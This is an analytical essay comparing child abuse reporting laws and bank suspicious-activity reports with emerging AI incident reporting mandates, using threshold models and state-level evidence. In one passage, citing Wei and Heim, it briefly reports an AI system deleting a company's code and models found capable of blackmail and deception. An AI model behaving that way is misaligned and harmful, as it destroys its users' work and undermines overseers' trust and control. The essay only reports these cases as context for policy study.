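# What child abuse reporting laws predict for AI incident reporting mandates

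## Reporting duties and what makes a report useful

A mandatory reporting law requires certain people or organisations to tell a public authority when they learn of, or suspect, a certain kind of harm. The most familiar American example is child abuse reporting. A teacher who suspects that a parent is beating a pupil must report it to the state, and in nearly every state the teacher risks a penalty for not doing so. Governments have started to put similar duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions with such a mandate as of July 2025, China and the European Union (through its AI Act). California has since passed its own law, SB 53.

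AI incident reporting has very little track record. Child abuse reporting laws have existed in every US state for about sixty years, and people have long debated whether the reports protect children. That history is a good source of predictions for AI, though the comparison fails in one important respect, because the two kinds of report differ in who is accused.

### The parts of a reporting duty

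A reporting duty has six parts: the people who must report, the trigger (the legal wording that defines when a report is due), the deadline, the penalty for failing to report, the immunity for people who report in good faith, and the agency that receives the report.

In California, mandated reporters, the people legally obliged to report child abuse, must act when they know or reasonably suspect that a child is a victim of abuse or neglect. They must telephone immediately and send a written report within 36 hours, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). Failing to report is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in a county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019).

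The threshold for reporting largely determines which reports an agency receives, and child abuse law sets it low. Reporters must give the facts behind their suspicion but carry no burden of proof, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023). A few duties are narrower. Computer technicians in California must report an image of a child under 16 in a sexual act only if they have "knowledge of" the image or observe it. A teacher, by contrast, reports an inference from a bruise or a child's behaviour.

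Mandated reporters who are in doubt have a legal incentive to report, because staying silent may be a crime and a good-faith report carries almost no legal risk. About 49 states punish mandated reporters who knowingly or willfully fail to report, and the penalties specified in statutes range from 30 days to five years in jail and from $300 to $10,000 in fines, by Child Welfare Information Gateway's count in 2019. About 29 states also have penalties for false reports in their child protection laws, but only for deliberately false ones. Every state gives some form of immunity to people who report in good faith, and Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Immunity for Persons Who Report Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023) notes that this immunity holds even when investigators cannot fully substantiate the allegation. In about 17 states, the law presumes good faith until somebody proves otherwise.

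Many reporters work inside an institution, which complicates the question of who must report. In nine states, a staff member tells the head of the school or hospital, who must then make the report. In ten, the staff member reports to the authorities first and then informs the institution. Child Welfare Information Gateway also counts 17 states that keep the duty on the individual whatever the employer's internal policy, and 12 that forbid employers to prevent or discourage a report. These rules address the risk that an employee may know something the organisation would rather not disclose. The same risk arises under the AI laws because they place the reporting duties on the company.

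An initial report of child abuse can go by telephone to child protective services or to the police. If it goes to child protective services, the agency first decides whether to screen it in, meaning to accept it for investigation or assessment. An investigator may then substantiate the report by finding that maltreatment occurred under the state's legal standard of proof. A report protects no one if agency staff don't have time to read it properly, so the agency's capacity is as much a part of designing a reporting duty as the choice of what triggers a report.

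Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine industries including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, would add the purpose of the system to this list. Some systems exist to help an industry learn from failures, and others to hold somebody responsible. Few do both, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. A voluntary system for learning, for example, will not work if companies expect the regulator who receives their reports to fine them.

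### How child abuse reporting grew

In January 1962 the US Children's Bureau, a federal agency, brought 25 pediatricians, judges, lawyers, social workers and other experts to Washington for a one-day meeting on child abuse. C. Henry Kempe, who chaired the pediatrics department at the University of Colorado's medical school, took part in the Bureau's discussions. That year he published "The Battered-Child Syndrome" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The article described injuries that parents or caretakers had inflicted on children, usually very young ones, and then explained away with improbable stories. *The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act* (2014), the Children's Bureau's history of the federal law, credits the article with making child abuse a national issue "almost overnight".

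The Bureau held a second meeting, with legal experts, in May 1962. By the summer of 1963 it was distributing model language for a law requiring doctors and hospitals to report suspected abuse, and by 1967 every state had a reporting law of some kind.

The model duty covered only physical injury and applied only to people with medical training, who could tell a fall from a beating. The American Medical Association disliked even this, partly because it feared that parents would stop bringing injured children to doctors who had to report them. It wanted nurses, teachers and social workers to be required to report as well.

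Senator Walter Mondale held hearings in 1973, and President Nixon signed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act on January 31, 1974. The act offered states federal grants on conditions that included stronger reporting laws. The new National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect pressed states to cover neglect as well as abuse, keep reports confidential and give reporters immunity. According to the Children's Bureau, the grants were small, but their conditions shaped state systems.

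The duty has kept spreading since. By May 2023, health-care workers had to report in 46 states, school staff in 44, social workers in 41, police officers in 40 and clergy in 29, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway. The other four states, Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming, name no professions because they require everyone to report. In about 17 states, any person who suspects abuse or neglect must report it. Twelve states list commercial film processors and six list computer technicians, who see what their customers have photographed or stored. These workers are the closest equivalent in the statutes to a technology company that comes across a crime in a user's files.

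The number of reports grew as the duty to report expanded. Witnesses told Congress before the 1974 act that people reported some 60,000 children a year as abused. *Child Abuse Reporting* (Besharov and Laumann, 1996) gives about three million suspected cases for 1993. The earlier number was an estimate from a time when nobody counted systematically, but no plausible correction removes an increase of that size. The increase does not show how many more abused children the authorities found.

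### Precision, sensitivity and base rate

Two measures describe how well reporting works. Precision is the share of reports that turn out to be true or useful cases, and sensitivity is the share of true cases that somebody reports. A change that improves one often worsens the other. The size of this tradeoff depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything the reporter sees.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 children in a school district, or 2%, are abused. Teachers report 120 of the 200, a sensitivity of 60%. They also mistakenly report 5% of the other 9,800 children, or 490. The agency therefore receives 610 reports, of which 120 are true, a precision of about 20%.

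Suppose the state raises the penalty for failing to report, and the teachers begin reporting on weaker suspicion. They report 160 of the 200 abused children, but also 15% of the children who have not been abused. The last row of the table shows the results for the cautious teachers if abuse were one-tenth as common.

| | True cases | True cases reported | Mistaken reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
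|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious teachers | 200 | 120 | 490 | 60% | 20% |
| Readier teachers | 200 | 160 | 1,470 | 80% | 10% |
| Cautious teachers, rarer abuse | 20 | 12 | 499 | 60% | 2% |

The teachers who report more readily find 40 more abused children but also make 980 more mistaken reports. Only about 4% of the additional reports are true, compared with an average of 10%. Whether the additional reports are worthwhile depends on how much a mistaken report harms the family and burdens the investigator, and on how much a missed case harms the child.

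In the bottom row the teachers are exactly as skilled as in the top row, and yet 98% of their reports are wrong. With $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the share of harmless cases that reporters flag by mistake,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is very small, the mistakes in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true cases unless $f$ is very small too. An AI company that screens the conversations of a vast number of users for the few who plan violence works with a far lower base rate than a teacher, who sees a few dozen children and knows them.

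The table also shows that a system can have over-reporting and under-reporting at the same time, because the mistaken reports and the missed cases concern different children. In the top row, the agency gets four mistaken reports for every true one, and 80 abused children still go unnoticed. Even the teachers who report more readily miss 40.

Observers of the real system have described this problem. Douglas Besharov, the first director of the federal center, told Congress that before the 1974 act reports were growing faster than agencies could handle them, while detection stayed "haphazard and incomplete". Two decades later Besharov and Laumann wrote that investigators were finding as many as 65% of reports unsubstantiated while large numbers of endangered children still went unreported, and they treated the two problems as linked. Besharov's *Responding to Child Sexual Abuse* identified the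 same two problems in the reporting of sexual abuse and recommended clearer reporting laws, among other things.

The 65% figure needs care because an unsubstantiated report is one that investigators could not confirm to the legal standard, and some of those children had certainly been abused. Substantiation is a rough measure of whether abuse occurred, so any precision calculated from it is an estimate. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because unreported cases do not appear in the agency's records. Those records therefore show a reporting law's false alarms more clearly than the cases it misses, and the same will be true for AI incidents.

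### What an AI developer might have to report

"AI incident reporting" covers at least three different things. Wei and Heim's opening list of recent harms includes an example of each: an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, researchers showed that models were capable of blackmail and deception, and people used AI to help plan attacks with explosives.

The deleted code is an incident involving the developer's own model. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, so a near miss counts. The blackmail result is a dangerous capability found in testing that has not affected anyone yet. In Wei and Heim's scheme it is a hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. The explosives case is a user's misuse of the model, and a user's threat of violence belongs in the same category.

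When a company reports an incident or a dangerous capability, it makes a self-report, telling an authority about a flaw in its own product that often nobody else knows about. When it reports a user's conduct, it makes a third-party report. Technology companies already send third-party reports in bulk to the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual exploitation.

Child abuse reports are third-party reports almost by design. A teacher, for example, names a parent, who then faces the investigation. Most states keep the teacher's name confidential, and the law shields the teacher from lawsuits. People who report themselves get much less protection. Child Welfare Information Gateway lists 17 states that deny immunity from prosecution to anyone suspected of committing the abuse. At the 1973 hearings, a founder of the self-help group Parents Anonymous, who appeared as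 Jolly K., testified that she had abused her own child and that every agency she went to for help had turned her away.

Some reports cover both someone else's conduct and the reporter's own. A company that reports a user for planning a bombing may also have to reveal that its model answered the user's questions. Child abuse law raises the same problem when the abuse happens on an institution's own premises. Florida can fine a college or university up to $1 million for failing to report abuse on its property or at its events. That is a hundred times the highest ordinary fine that Child Welfare Information Gateway found for an individual who fails to report. Florida's legislators evidently thought that an institution with its own reputation at stake needed a stronger incentive to report than a teacher does.

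Will a legal duty to report give authorities information they can use, overwhelm them with reports that companies file to protect themselves, or lead companies not to report at all?

The optimistic case for reporting mandates is that developers see failures and users that no regulator can see, and a duty to report moves some of that knowledge to people who can act on it. Coverage can be high in other industries. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But bird strikes are easy to report because they are unmistakable and usually nobody's fault.

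A mandate may instead lead to defensive reporting, in which people file mainly to avoid blame, even when they doubt that the case is real. Mical Raz, a physician and historian at the University of Rochester, argued along these lines in 2021 testimony against a plan to widen the reporting duty in Massachusetts. "More reporting does not equal more accurate reporting," Raz said, and warned that a flood of weak reports could draw investigators away from children in real danger. The argument applies fairly directly to an AI company's reports about its users, since the user bears most of the harm from a mistake. It applies less well to self-reports, because a developer that discloses a failure of its own model bears much of the harm itself and may fear disclosure more than the penalty for silence.

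## How penalties and doubt shape the decision to report

Raz's flood of weak reports and the developer's fear of disclosure both start with the decision whether to report. A simple model of that decision assumes a reporter who cares only about penalties and costs. Few people are like that, but a legislature that fines failure to report is relying on the fine to change some decisions, and the model gives a rough idea of when it will.

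### The filing threshold

Suppose a reporter comes across a case that may or may not meet the trigger. Let $p$ be the probability that the case is reportable, $q$ the chance that the authorities later discover the reporter's silence, and $F$ the penalty for it. Staying silent then carries an expected penalty of $p\,q\,F$. Filing costs $c$, mostly in staff time, and may also do the reporter some harm $r$, such as bad publicity or a lawsuit. The reporter files when

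$$p\,q\,F > c + r$$

Dividing both sides by $qF$ gives the filing threshold, the probability above which it pays to report:

$$p^* = \frac{c + r}{q\,F}$$

An AI company notices a user who might be planning violence, and the law requires a report and gives immunity for reports made in good faith. (The numbers in these examples are illustrations, not estimates.) Filing costs $200, and immunity reduces $r$ to zero. If the user does attack someone, the police may well ask for the conversations, so $q$ is 0.5. With a penalty of $40,000, the threshold is 200/20,000, or 1%. The company therefore saves money on average by reporting even users it thinks are almost certainly harmless.

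Now suppose the company finds that its own model has caused a reportable incident. Engineers have to reconstruct what happened, so filing costs $20,000, and the company expects to lose $5 million in contracts and reputation once the news is out. Outsiders are unlikely to find out on their own, so $q$ is 0.2. The penalty is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The threshold is 5,020,000/200,000, or about 25. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty alone would not lead the company to report, even if it were certain that the law required it to. The fine would have to exceed $25.1 million to change that.

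The same company could therefore bury the police in reports about its users while telling the regulator nothing about itself.

The second calculation somewhat understates the incentive to report, because silence doesn't always avoid the $5 million loss. If the story leaks, the company suffers the bad publicity anyway and pays the fine as well. A company that is sure the incident is reportable should therefore compare $q(F + r)$ with $c + r$, and with these numbers it files once the chance of discovery passes about 84%. That threshold is high, but a $1 million fine can still persuade a company whose incidents tend to become public. Anything that makes discovery more likely, such as employees who can safely talk to the regulator, raises the expected loss from both the fine and the bad publicity.

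The model leaves out most of the reasons people would give for their reporting decisions. A nurse may want to protect the child, or worry that a report will wreck the family's trust in the clinic. An engineer may also act on conscience, and a company may want to stay on good terms with its regulator, protect its users' privacy or fix a fault before it hurts somebody. These motives can push a report above or below the threshold, but a penalty still pushes people toward reporting on weaker and weaker suspicion when $r$ is small.

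### What a low threshold does to the receiver

A 1% threshold is cheap for the reporter but not for the agency that has to sort through the reports.

Suppose 100 of a million events are true cases, and an agency has enough staff to investigate 1,000 reports. Cautious reporters flag 70% of the true cases and 0.1% of the other events. Less cautious reporters flag 90% of the true cases and 1% of the others. If the agency picks which reports to investigate at random, the results are as follows.

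| | Cautious reporters | Readier reporters |
|---|---|---|
| True cases reported | 70 | 90 |
| Mistaken reports | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Total reports | 1,070 | 10,089 |
| True cases found in 1,000 investigations | about 65 | about 9 |

The readier reporters send in 20 more true cases, and the agency finds about 56 fewer.

Agencies don't pick reports at random, and ranking them well can reverse this result. The agency can investigate roughly the top tenth of the larger pile. If its ranking puts 73% of the true reports in that tenth, it finds about as many cases as it would with cautious reporters. At 78% it finds 70, which is every true case the cautious reporters sent. Above 78%, the agency catches more cases with the larger pile, though 9,999 people or companies have still been wrongly reported. Ranking hardly matters for the smaller pile, since the agency can investigate nearly all of it.

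So the harm from over-reporting depends heavily on whether the agency can tell good reports from bad ones, which depends on what the reports contain. The reporter's own estimate of $p$ would be the most useful information for ranking reports, but a standard form usually has no place for it. A company that thinks one user has a 60% chance of being dangerous and another a 2% chance may send two reports that look much the same.

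### Crying wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts uses bank reports of suspected money laundering to argue that more reports can mean less information. Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction looks as if it may involve a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and investigators use them to choose targets. The government introduced SARs in 1996 and left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't design their transactions around a fixed rule.

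Takáts (2006), in an earlier draft with the same title, sets out five assumptions:

- A short report can't convey everything the bank knows about a transaction.
- The government fines banks for failing to report money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.
- The bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal.
- The bank has to monitor transactions as well as report them, and both cost money.
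- Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it made its decision.

In the model, a bank handles a single transfer, which is money laundering with probability $\alpha$. If the bank pays a monitoring cost $m$, it gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is correct with probability $\delta$. It can then pay $c$ to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank files a report, decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

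When fines are low, the bank doesn't monitor and reports nothing. Over a middle range, it monitors and reports only the transfers with a high signal, which is what the government wants. When fines are higher still, it reports every transfer, because $p\,q\,F$ exceeds $c$ even for those with a low signal. The fine at which this starts is given by the earlier filing threshold with $r$ set to zero.

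If banks report every transfer, the government learns no more than if they report none. In the model, the chance of a successful prosecution therefore rises with the fine at first and later falls back to where it started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the banks have paid for monitoring and filing that brought no benefit.

Sometimes the useful middle range doesn't exist. It exists only if

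$$m \le \frac{(1-\alpha)(2\delta-1)}{1-\delta}\,c$$

A fine can make a bank monitor transfers without making it report all of them only if monitoring doesn't cost too much relative to filing a report. If 1% of transfers are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring can cost up to about eight times as much as filing. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, monitoring has to cost less than half as much as filing. When signals are weak and reports cost little to file, any fine big enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. An AI company that screens conversations for violent intent and files reports automatically could easily be in this position.

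Based on this model, Takáts recommends lower fines and a fine-free period for banks that have reported well. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others slightly less informative and banks otherwise have no reason to care. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without losing the incentive. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government already investigates serious crimes harder, which raises $q$, so a smaller $F$ is enough. For this reason, Takáts thought the increases in fines under the Patriot Act of 2001 might have been a mistake.

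The model has no $r$ because it assumes the bank is an honest informant with nothing to hide. Lower fines might improve an AI company's reports about its users, but they would make the company even less likely to report its own failures.

### Does the theory fit the evidence?

The American record up to 2004 looked like crying wolf. According to Takáts, fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for failures to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly flat. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers one country over a short period, and prosecutions could have fallen for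 reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports.

In *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions one to five years later. Countries with more reports later had more convictions, and the pattern held when the researchers compared each country with itself over time. But it became statistically insignificant once they also removed trends common to all the countries. This suggests that a rising number of reports is poor evidence that a reporting law is working, though it doesn't confirm the theory's prediction that excessive reporting leads to fewer successful prosecutions.

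The Italian evidence is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after on-site inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspections make it more likely that the authorities will discover a bank's failure to report, so these banks may have been in the part of the model where more pressure still helps. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, however, concluded that Italian bankers probably do cry wolf. Jensen and colleagues also cite Italian work suggesting that some banks substantially under-report high-risk transactions. As with child abuse, over-reporting and under-reporting can occur together.

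### Are unread reports wasted?

American financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything looks suspicious.

The share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) that investigators follow up is poorly known. FinCEN itself receives little data from law enforcement on how agencies use the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Critics often put the share at only 4%, a figure the House Financial Services Committee (2026) used in a June letter to FinCEN. The figure is old and comes from an interested party, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and studied more than 640,000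 SARs that banks filed in 2017. It probably misses a good deal, because a bank can't see an investigator reading its report in a government database. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, has a similar figure of 5.4%, but that is the share of currency transaction reports, not SARs, that law enforcement accessed from 2014 through 2023.

The authorities reply that the reports are valuable as a searchable archive. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened that year, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing. About 90% of users who answered a FinCEN survey said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

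Far fewer cases begin with a report. For the tax investigators, 11.7% did, and most of those started from a suspicious activity report (SAR). *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that this share came to about 275 investigations from filings of every kind. By FinCEN's percentages, the total would be about 308, and 275 is closer to the number that started from SARs alone. Both numbers cover only one agency. The correction does not affect Anthony's main point that if most reports help only after investigators already have a suspect, investigators could get the same records with a warrant.

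The disagreement is partly about two different uses of reports. Extra reports do little harm in an archive, because an investigator who searches for a name finds it however many other names are in the database, but they make an alarm less useful, because somebody has to notice the right report in time. Reports that a user may be about to attack somebody are alarms, so the usefulness of SARs as an archive is weak evidence that large numbers of such reports would help.

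Banks reply that penalties for omissions make them file reports of little value. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testified for the Bank Policy Institute that one rule requires a suspicious activity report (SAR) whenever a bank can't identify a lawful purpose for a transaction. Court also described a bank that law enforcement praised for an investigation and examiners criticized for its paperwork on the same case. Examiners aren't allowed to know how investigators use SARs, so they can check a bank's procedures much more easily than the value of its reports. This caution also harms customers when banks close accounts that look risky.

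### Attempts to raise the threshold

The recent American reforms try to reduce defensive reporting, and each one changes a different part of the filing decision.

In October 2025 regulators made it cheaper not to file a SAR. The NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, and other agencies published guidance that the law doesn't require banks to document decisions against filing. Banks had complained that examiners expected this paperwork for every such decision. If the paperwork costs $n$, the threshold for a third-party report falls from $c/(qF)$ to $(c-n)/(qF)$. With the earlier numbers and $n$ at $150, it falls from 1% to 0.25%, and if the paperwork costs as much as filing, the bank may as well report everything. According to Court, the guidance also clarifies that a transaction just under the $10,000 cash limit doesn't by itself call for a SAR.

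Proposals from 2026 would lower the expected penalty for an isolated mistake. FinCEN's April proposal would reserve significant enforcement for systemic or serious failures in running a compliance program, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar change in July (Campbell, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*, 2026), and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described it as a proposal in late October. Large penalties remain for deliberate violations. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August, according to the same issue of the *Quarterly*. A bill advanced by a House committee would also raise the dollar amounts at which banks must report.

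Technology may instead increase filings by reducing the time each report takes. Banks told the Bank Policy Institute that a SAR takes them 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If software cut the banks' figure to FinCEN's, the filing threshold would fall to less than a tenth of its present level. Thomson Reuters' *AI driven SARs* predicts a surge in filings from AI agents, largely for this reason. The 4.8 million SARs in FinCEN's latest count were all filed before the October 2025 guidance, so they can't show whether the reforms have had any effect.

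## What child abuse reporting laws did to the number and accuracy of reports

Child protection agencies track the outcomes of the reports they receive better than FinCEN does. They log most hotline reports, note which ones staff screened in, and record a finding for most investigations. The states have shared these records with the federal Children's Bureau since the early 1990s. Researchers can therefore estimate how many confirmed cases and how many unconfirmed reports a new reporting duty adds.

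### The national figures

American agencies received an estimated 4.365 million hotline reports in fiscal year 2024, or 59.3 per 1,000 children, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentator's analysis of the latest federal data. The total is an estimate because a few states don't say how many reports they screen out. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives 4,087,496, which doesn't include an estimate of those states' missing reports.

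Agencies screened in 47.1% of the reports. The children in the accepted reports fared as follows.

| Outcome, fiscal year 2024 | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Maltreatment substantiated | 15.8% |
| Maltreatment not substantiated | 56.2% |
| Alternative response (help for the family, no finding) | 13.9% |
| No allegation about this child, such as a sibling | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

The system's precision, meaning the share of reported children found to be victims, depends on which children are counted. It is about 22% among children for whom investigators decided whether to substantiate an allegation, and about 16% among all children in accepted reports. Including children in screened-out reports lowers it to about 7%, based on the 546,159 victims and 7,782,000 reported children in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). The 7% figure is somewhat too low because the Bureau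 counts each victim once but may count a child again for each additional report.

Professionals submitted 70.9% of the accepted reports in 2023, including 21.4% from police and other legal staff, 21.1% from school staff and 11.2% from medical staff. Friends, neighbours, relatives and other nonprofessionals submitted 14.8%, and the rest came from anonymous or unclassified sources. Reports from professionals who work with children can still be inaccurate. In Pennsylvania between 2015 and 2019, educators filed more reports than any other group of mandated reporters and had the lowest share substantiated, according to an analysis quoted in Taylor English's *Pennsylvania's Mandated Reporter Law Increased Reports But Not Detection*.

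National trends are weak evidence of what the laws do. Finkelhor and Saito (2026) point out in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* that reports have increased over the long run while substantiated cases have declined. Substantiated cases may have declined partly because fewer parents mistreat their children, but agencies have also become more selective. They screened in 57.6% of reports in 2017 and ten points less in 2024. The effect of a reporting duty is easier to isolate in places where the duty changed on a known date.

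### Western Australia's first mandate

Western Australia had no mandatory reporting until January 1, 2009. From that date, a new law required doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to make a report if they believed, on reasonable grounds, that a child had been or was being sexually abused. The law did not cover physical abuse or neglect.

In 2016 Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman published an analysis of the state's records for the three years before the law and the four years after. After the law, the mandated professionals filed an average of 3.7 times as many reports a year. The agency investigated three times as many and substantiated twice as many, according to a later summary in *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020).

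Mandate Now (2016), a British group that campaigns for mandatory reporting, gives some of the numbers behind these ratios. Before the law, the agency substantiated about 160 of these professionals' reports a year, and teachers and police officers together filed about 580. If 580 is close to the total for all the mandated professions, the law brought in about 1,570 extra reports and 160 extra confirmed cases a year, or about ten reports for each case. The true ratio is probably a little higher, since doctors and nurses were also reporting.

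Mandate Now described the fall in the substantiation rate as modest. By the averages above, the substantiated share fell by about a third among investigated reports and by nearly half among all reports. Whether that is modest depends on what one expected, but it is much smaller than the collapse in the crying-wolf model.

Many of the extra cases came late. Just after the law took effect, the share of reports that the agency investigated dropped sharply and didn't recover until 2011. Substantiated cases then reached about 380 a year. The four-year average was about 320, so the first two years must have averaged closer to 260. Some of the benefit seems to have come only once the agency could deal with the reports.

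Evidence from Victoria makes the effect of reporting laws harder to interpret. Victoria had required professionals to report sexual abuse since 1993 and didn't change its law in this period. The figures below count reported children per 100,000, whoever made the report.

| Sexual abuse reports | Western Australia | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | about 310 | about 335 |
| 2009 | about 540 | about 335 |
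| 2012 | about 630 | 580 |

In 2009 reports jumped in Western Australia and stayed level in Victoria, which is good evidence that Western Australia's new reporting duty caused the jump. But by 2012 Victoria's rate had risen by about 73% without any new duty. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* attributes some of the growth to public awareness after major social events. A researcher looking only at 2006 and 2012 might have concluded that the law made little difference.

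Publicity probably mattered in Western Australia as well. Reports of physical abuse there rose by more than a third in 2009, though nobody was required to make them, and later fell most of the way back.

The longer record in Victoria also suggests that the law did not cause the whole increase in reports. Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues (2017), in *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls*, followed reports there for 20 years. The number of reports that led to a substantiation, a finding of harm or the provision of services rose twelvefold for boys and nearly fivefold for girls. But most of the increase came between 2009 and 2012, at least 15 years after the reporting duty began.

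### Pennsylvania's wider mandate

Pennsylvania already had a reporting law when a court convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach at Penn State University, of sexually abusing boys over a period of 15 years. University officials had known of allegations against him. The old law only required staff who suspected abuse to tell a supervisor, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017).

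From the end of 2014, the legislature required nearly every adult who worked or volunteered with children to report suspected abuse to the state hotline. At the same time, it widened the definition of abuse and raised the maximum penalty for failing to report abuse to ten years in prison. It gave the agencies no extra money, according to ProPublica, which investigated the results with NBC News.

The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *2016 Pennsylvania Child Protective Services* shows that reports of suspected abuse rose from 29,517 in 2014 to 42,018 in 2015. Substantiated reports rose from about 3,100 to 4,305, so there were about ten extra reports for each extra substantiated one, much as in Western Australia. Earlier state figures, in the Associated Press' *State data*, show an increase of only 863 substantiated reports, which implies a ratio of about 13.

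ProPublica and NBC News used federal data to compare longer periods. Nearly 200,000 children were reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect in 2015–2019, 72% more than in 2010–2014. Caseworkers confirmed about 6,000 more children as victims than in the earlier period, or about one for every 14 additional children reported.

The additional reports after the reforms were not much less likely to be substantiated than the old ones. Reports rose 42% from 2014 to 2015, while the share that caseworkers substantiated fell from about 10.5% to 10.2% by the state's later figures, or from 11.4% to 10.4% by the earlier figures. ProPublica described the result as a flood of unfounded reports, and caseworkers did dismiss roughly nine allegations in ten, but they had dismissed nearly as large a share before the reforms.

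The wider definition of abuse makes this comparison look better than it should. Some of the extra confirmed cases involved conduct or perpetrators that wouldn't have counted in 2014. When a law makes more things reportable, the share of reports that are confirmed can hold steady even if reporters become less careful.

The figures for sexual abuse, the crime that prompted the reforms, are much less encouraging. Investigations covered 29,766 children in the earlier five years and 42,366 in the later five, but the number of confirmed victims stayed at about 10,400, so the confirmed share fell from about 35% to 25%. Because confirmed maltreatment was declining nationally, there may have been a small gain despite the flat total, but a large one seems unlikely.

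| Change in the duty | Extra reports or reported children | Extra confirmed | Extra reports per extra confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, sexual abuse, per year | about 1,570 | about 160 | about 10 |
| Pennsylvania, all abuse, 2014 to 2015 | 12,501 | about 1,200 | about 10 |
| Pennsylvania, all abuse, five-year periods | about 84,000 | about 6,000 | about 14 |
| Pennsylvania, sexual abuse, five-year periods | 12,600 | about 0 | no gain to divide by |

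Sexual abuse findings doubled in Western Australia but stayed about the same in Pennsylvania, probably because Western Australia had started with no mandate. Its new law applied to teachers and doctors who saw children every day and had often not reported their suspicions. Pennsylvania's teachers and doctors already had a duty to report, so the reforms mostly added people who knew less and gave everyone more reason to report on weak suspicion. If so, a first duty on AI companies to report dangerous users may reveal more real cases than later expansions of it.

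Critics of Pennsylvania's reforms also often cite the more than one million reports that the hotline received in the five years after the reforms took effect. Over 800,000 of these concerned lower-level neglect. Counties kept neglect reports of this kind until 2015, when the state began to collect them centrally, according to Pennsylvania Partnerships for Children's *The State of Child Welfare* (2017). There is therefore no earlier statewide total to compare with the million reports.

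Pennsylvania officials estimated in early 2015 that four in ten callers to the hotline hung up after long waits. The state later added workers and better equipment, but the number of reports never went back down. The state's Department of Human Services counted 41,070 reports of suspected abuse in 2024 and 39,486 in 2025, close to the first-year level.

### States where every adult must report

Some states go further than Pennsylvania and require everyone to report suspected abuse. In *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) used national records of 204,414 children reported as suspected victims of physical abuse in 2013 to compare the rates of total and confirmed reports in states with and without this universal duty. They looked separately at reports from professionals and from everyone else.

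The universal duty to report was not correlated with finding more physically abused children, according to Penn LDI's *Preventing Child Abuse*, a university summary of the study. ProPublica writes that it also led to more unfounded reports.

However, this compares different states in a single year, and states differ in far more than their reporting duties. In 2024, New Jersey, where everyone must report, found 1.2 victims per 1,000 children, while Maine found 15.4. Child Welfare Monitor doubts that Maine has more than ten times as much maltreatment, and attributes such gaps partly to differences in definitions, screening and standards of proof. Differences that large could easily hide a real effect of the universal duty, even after statistical adjustment.

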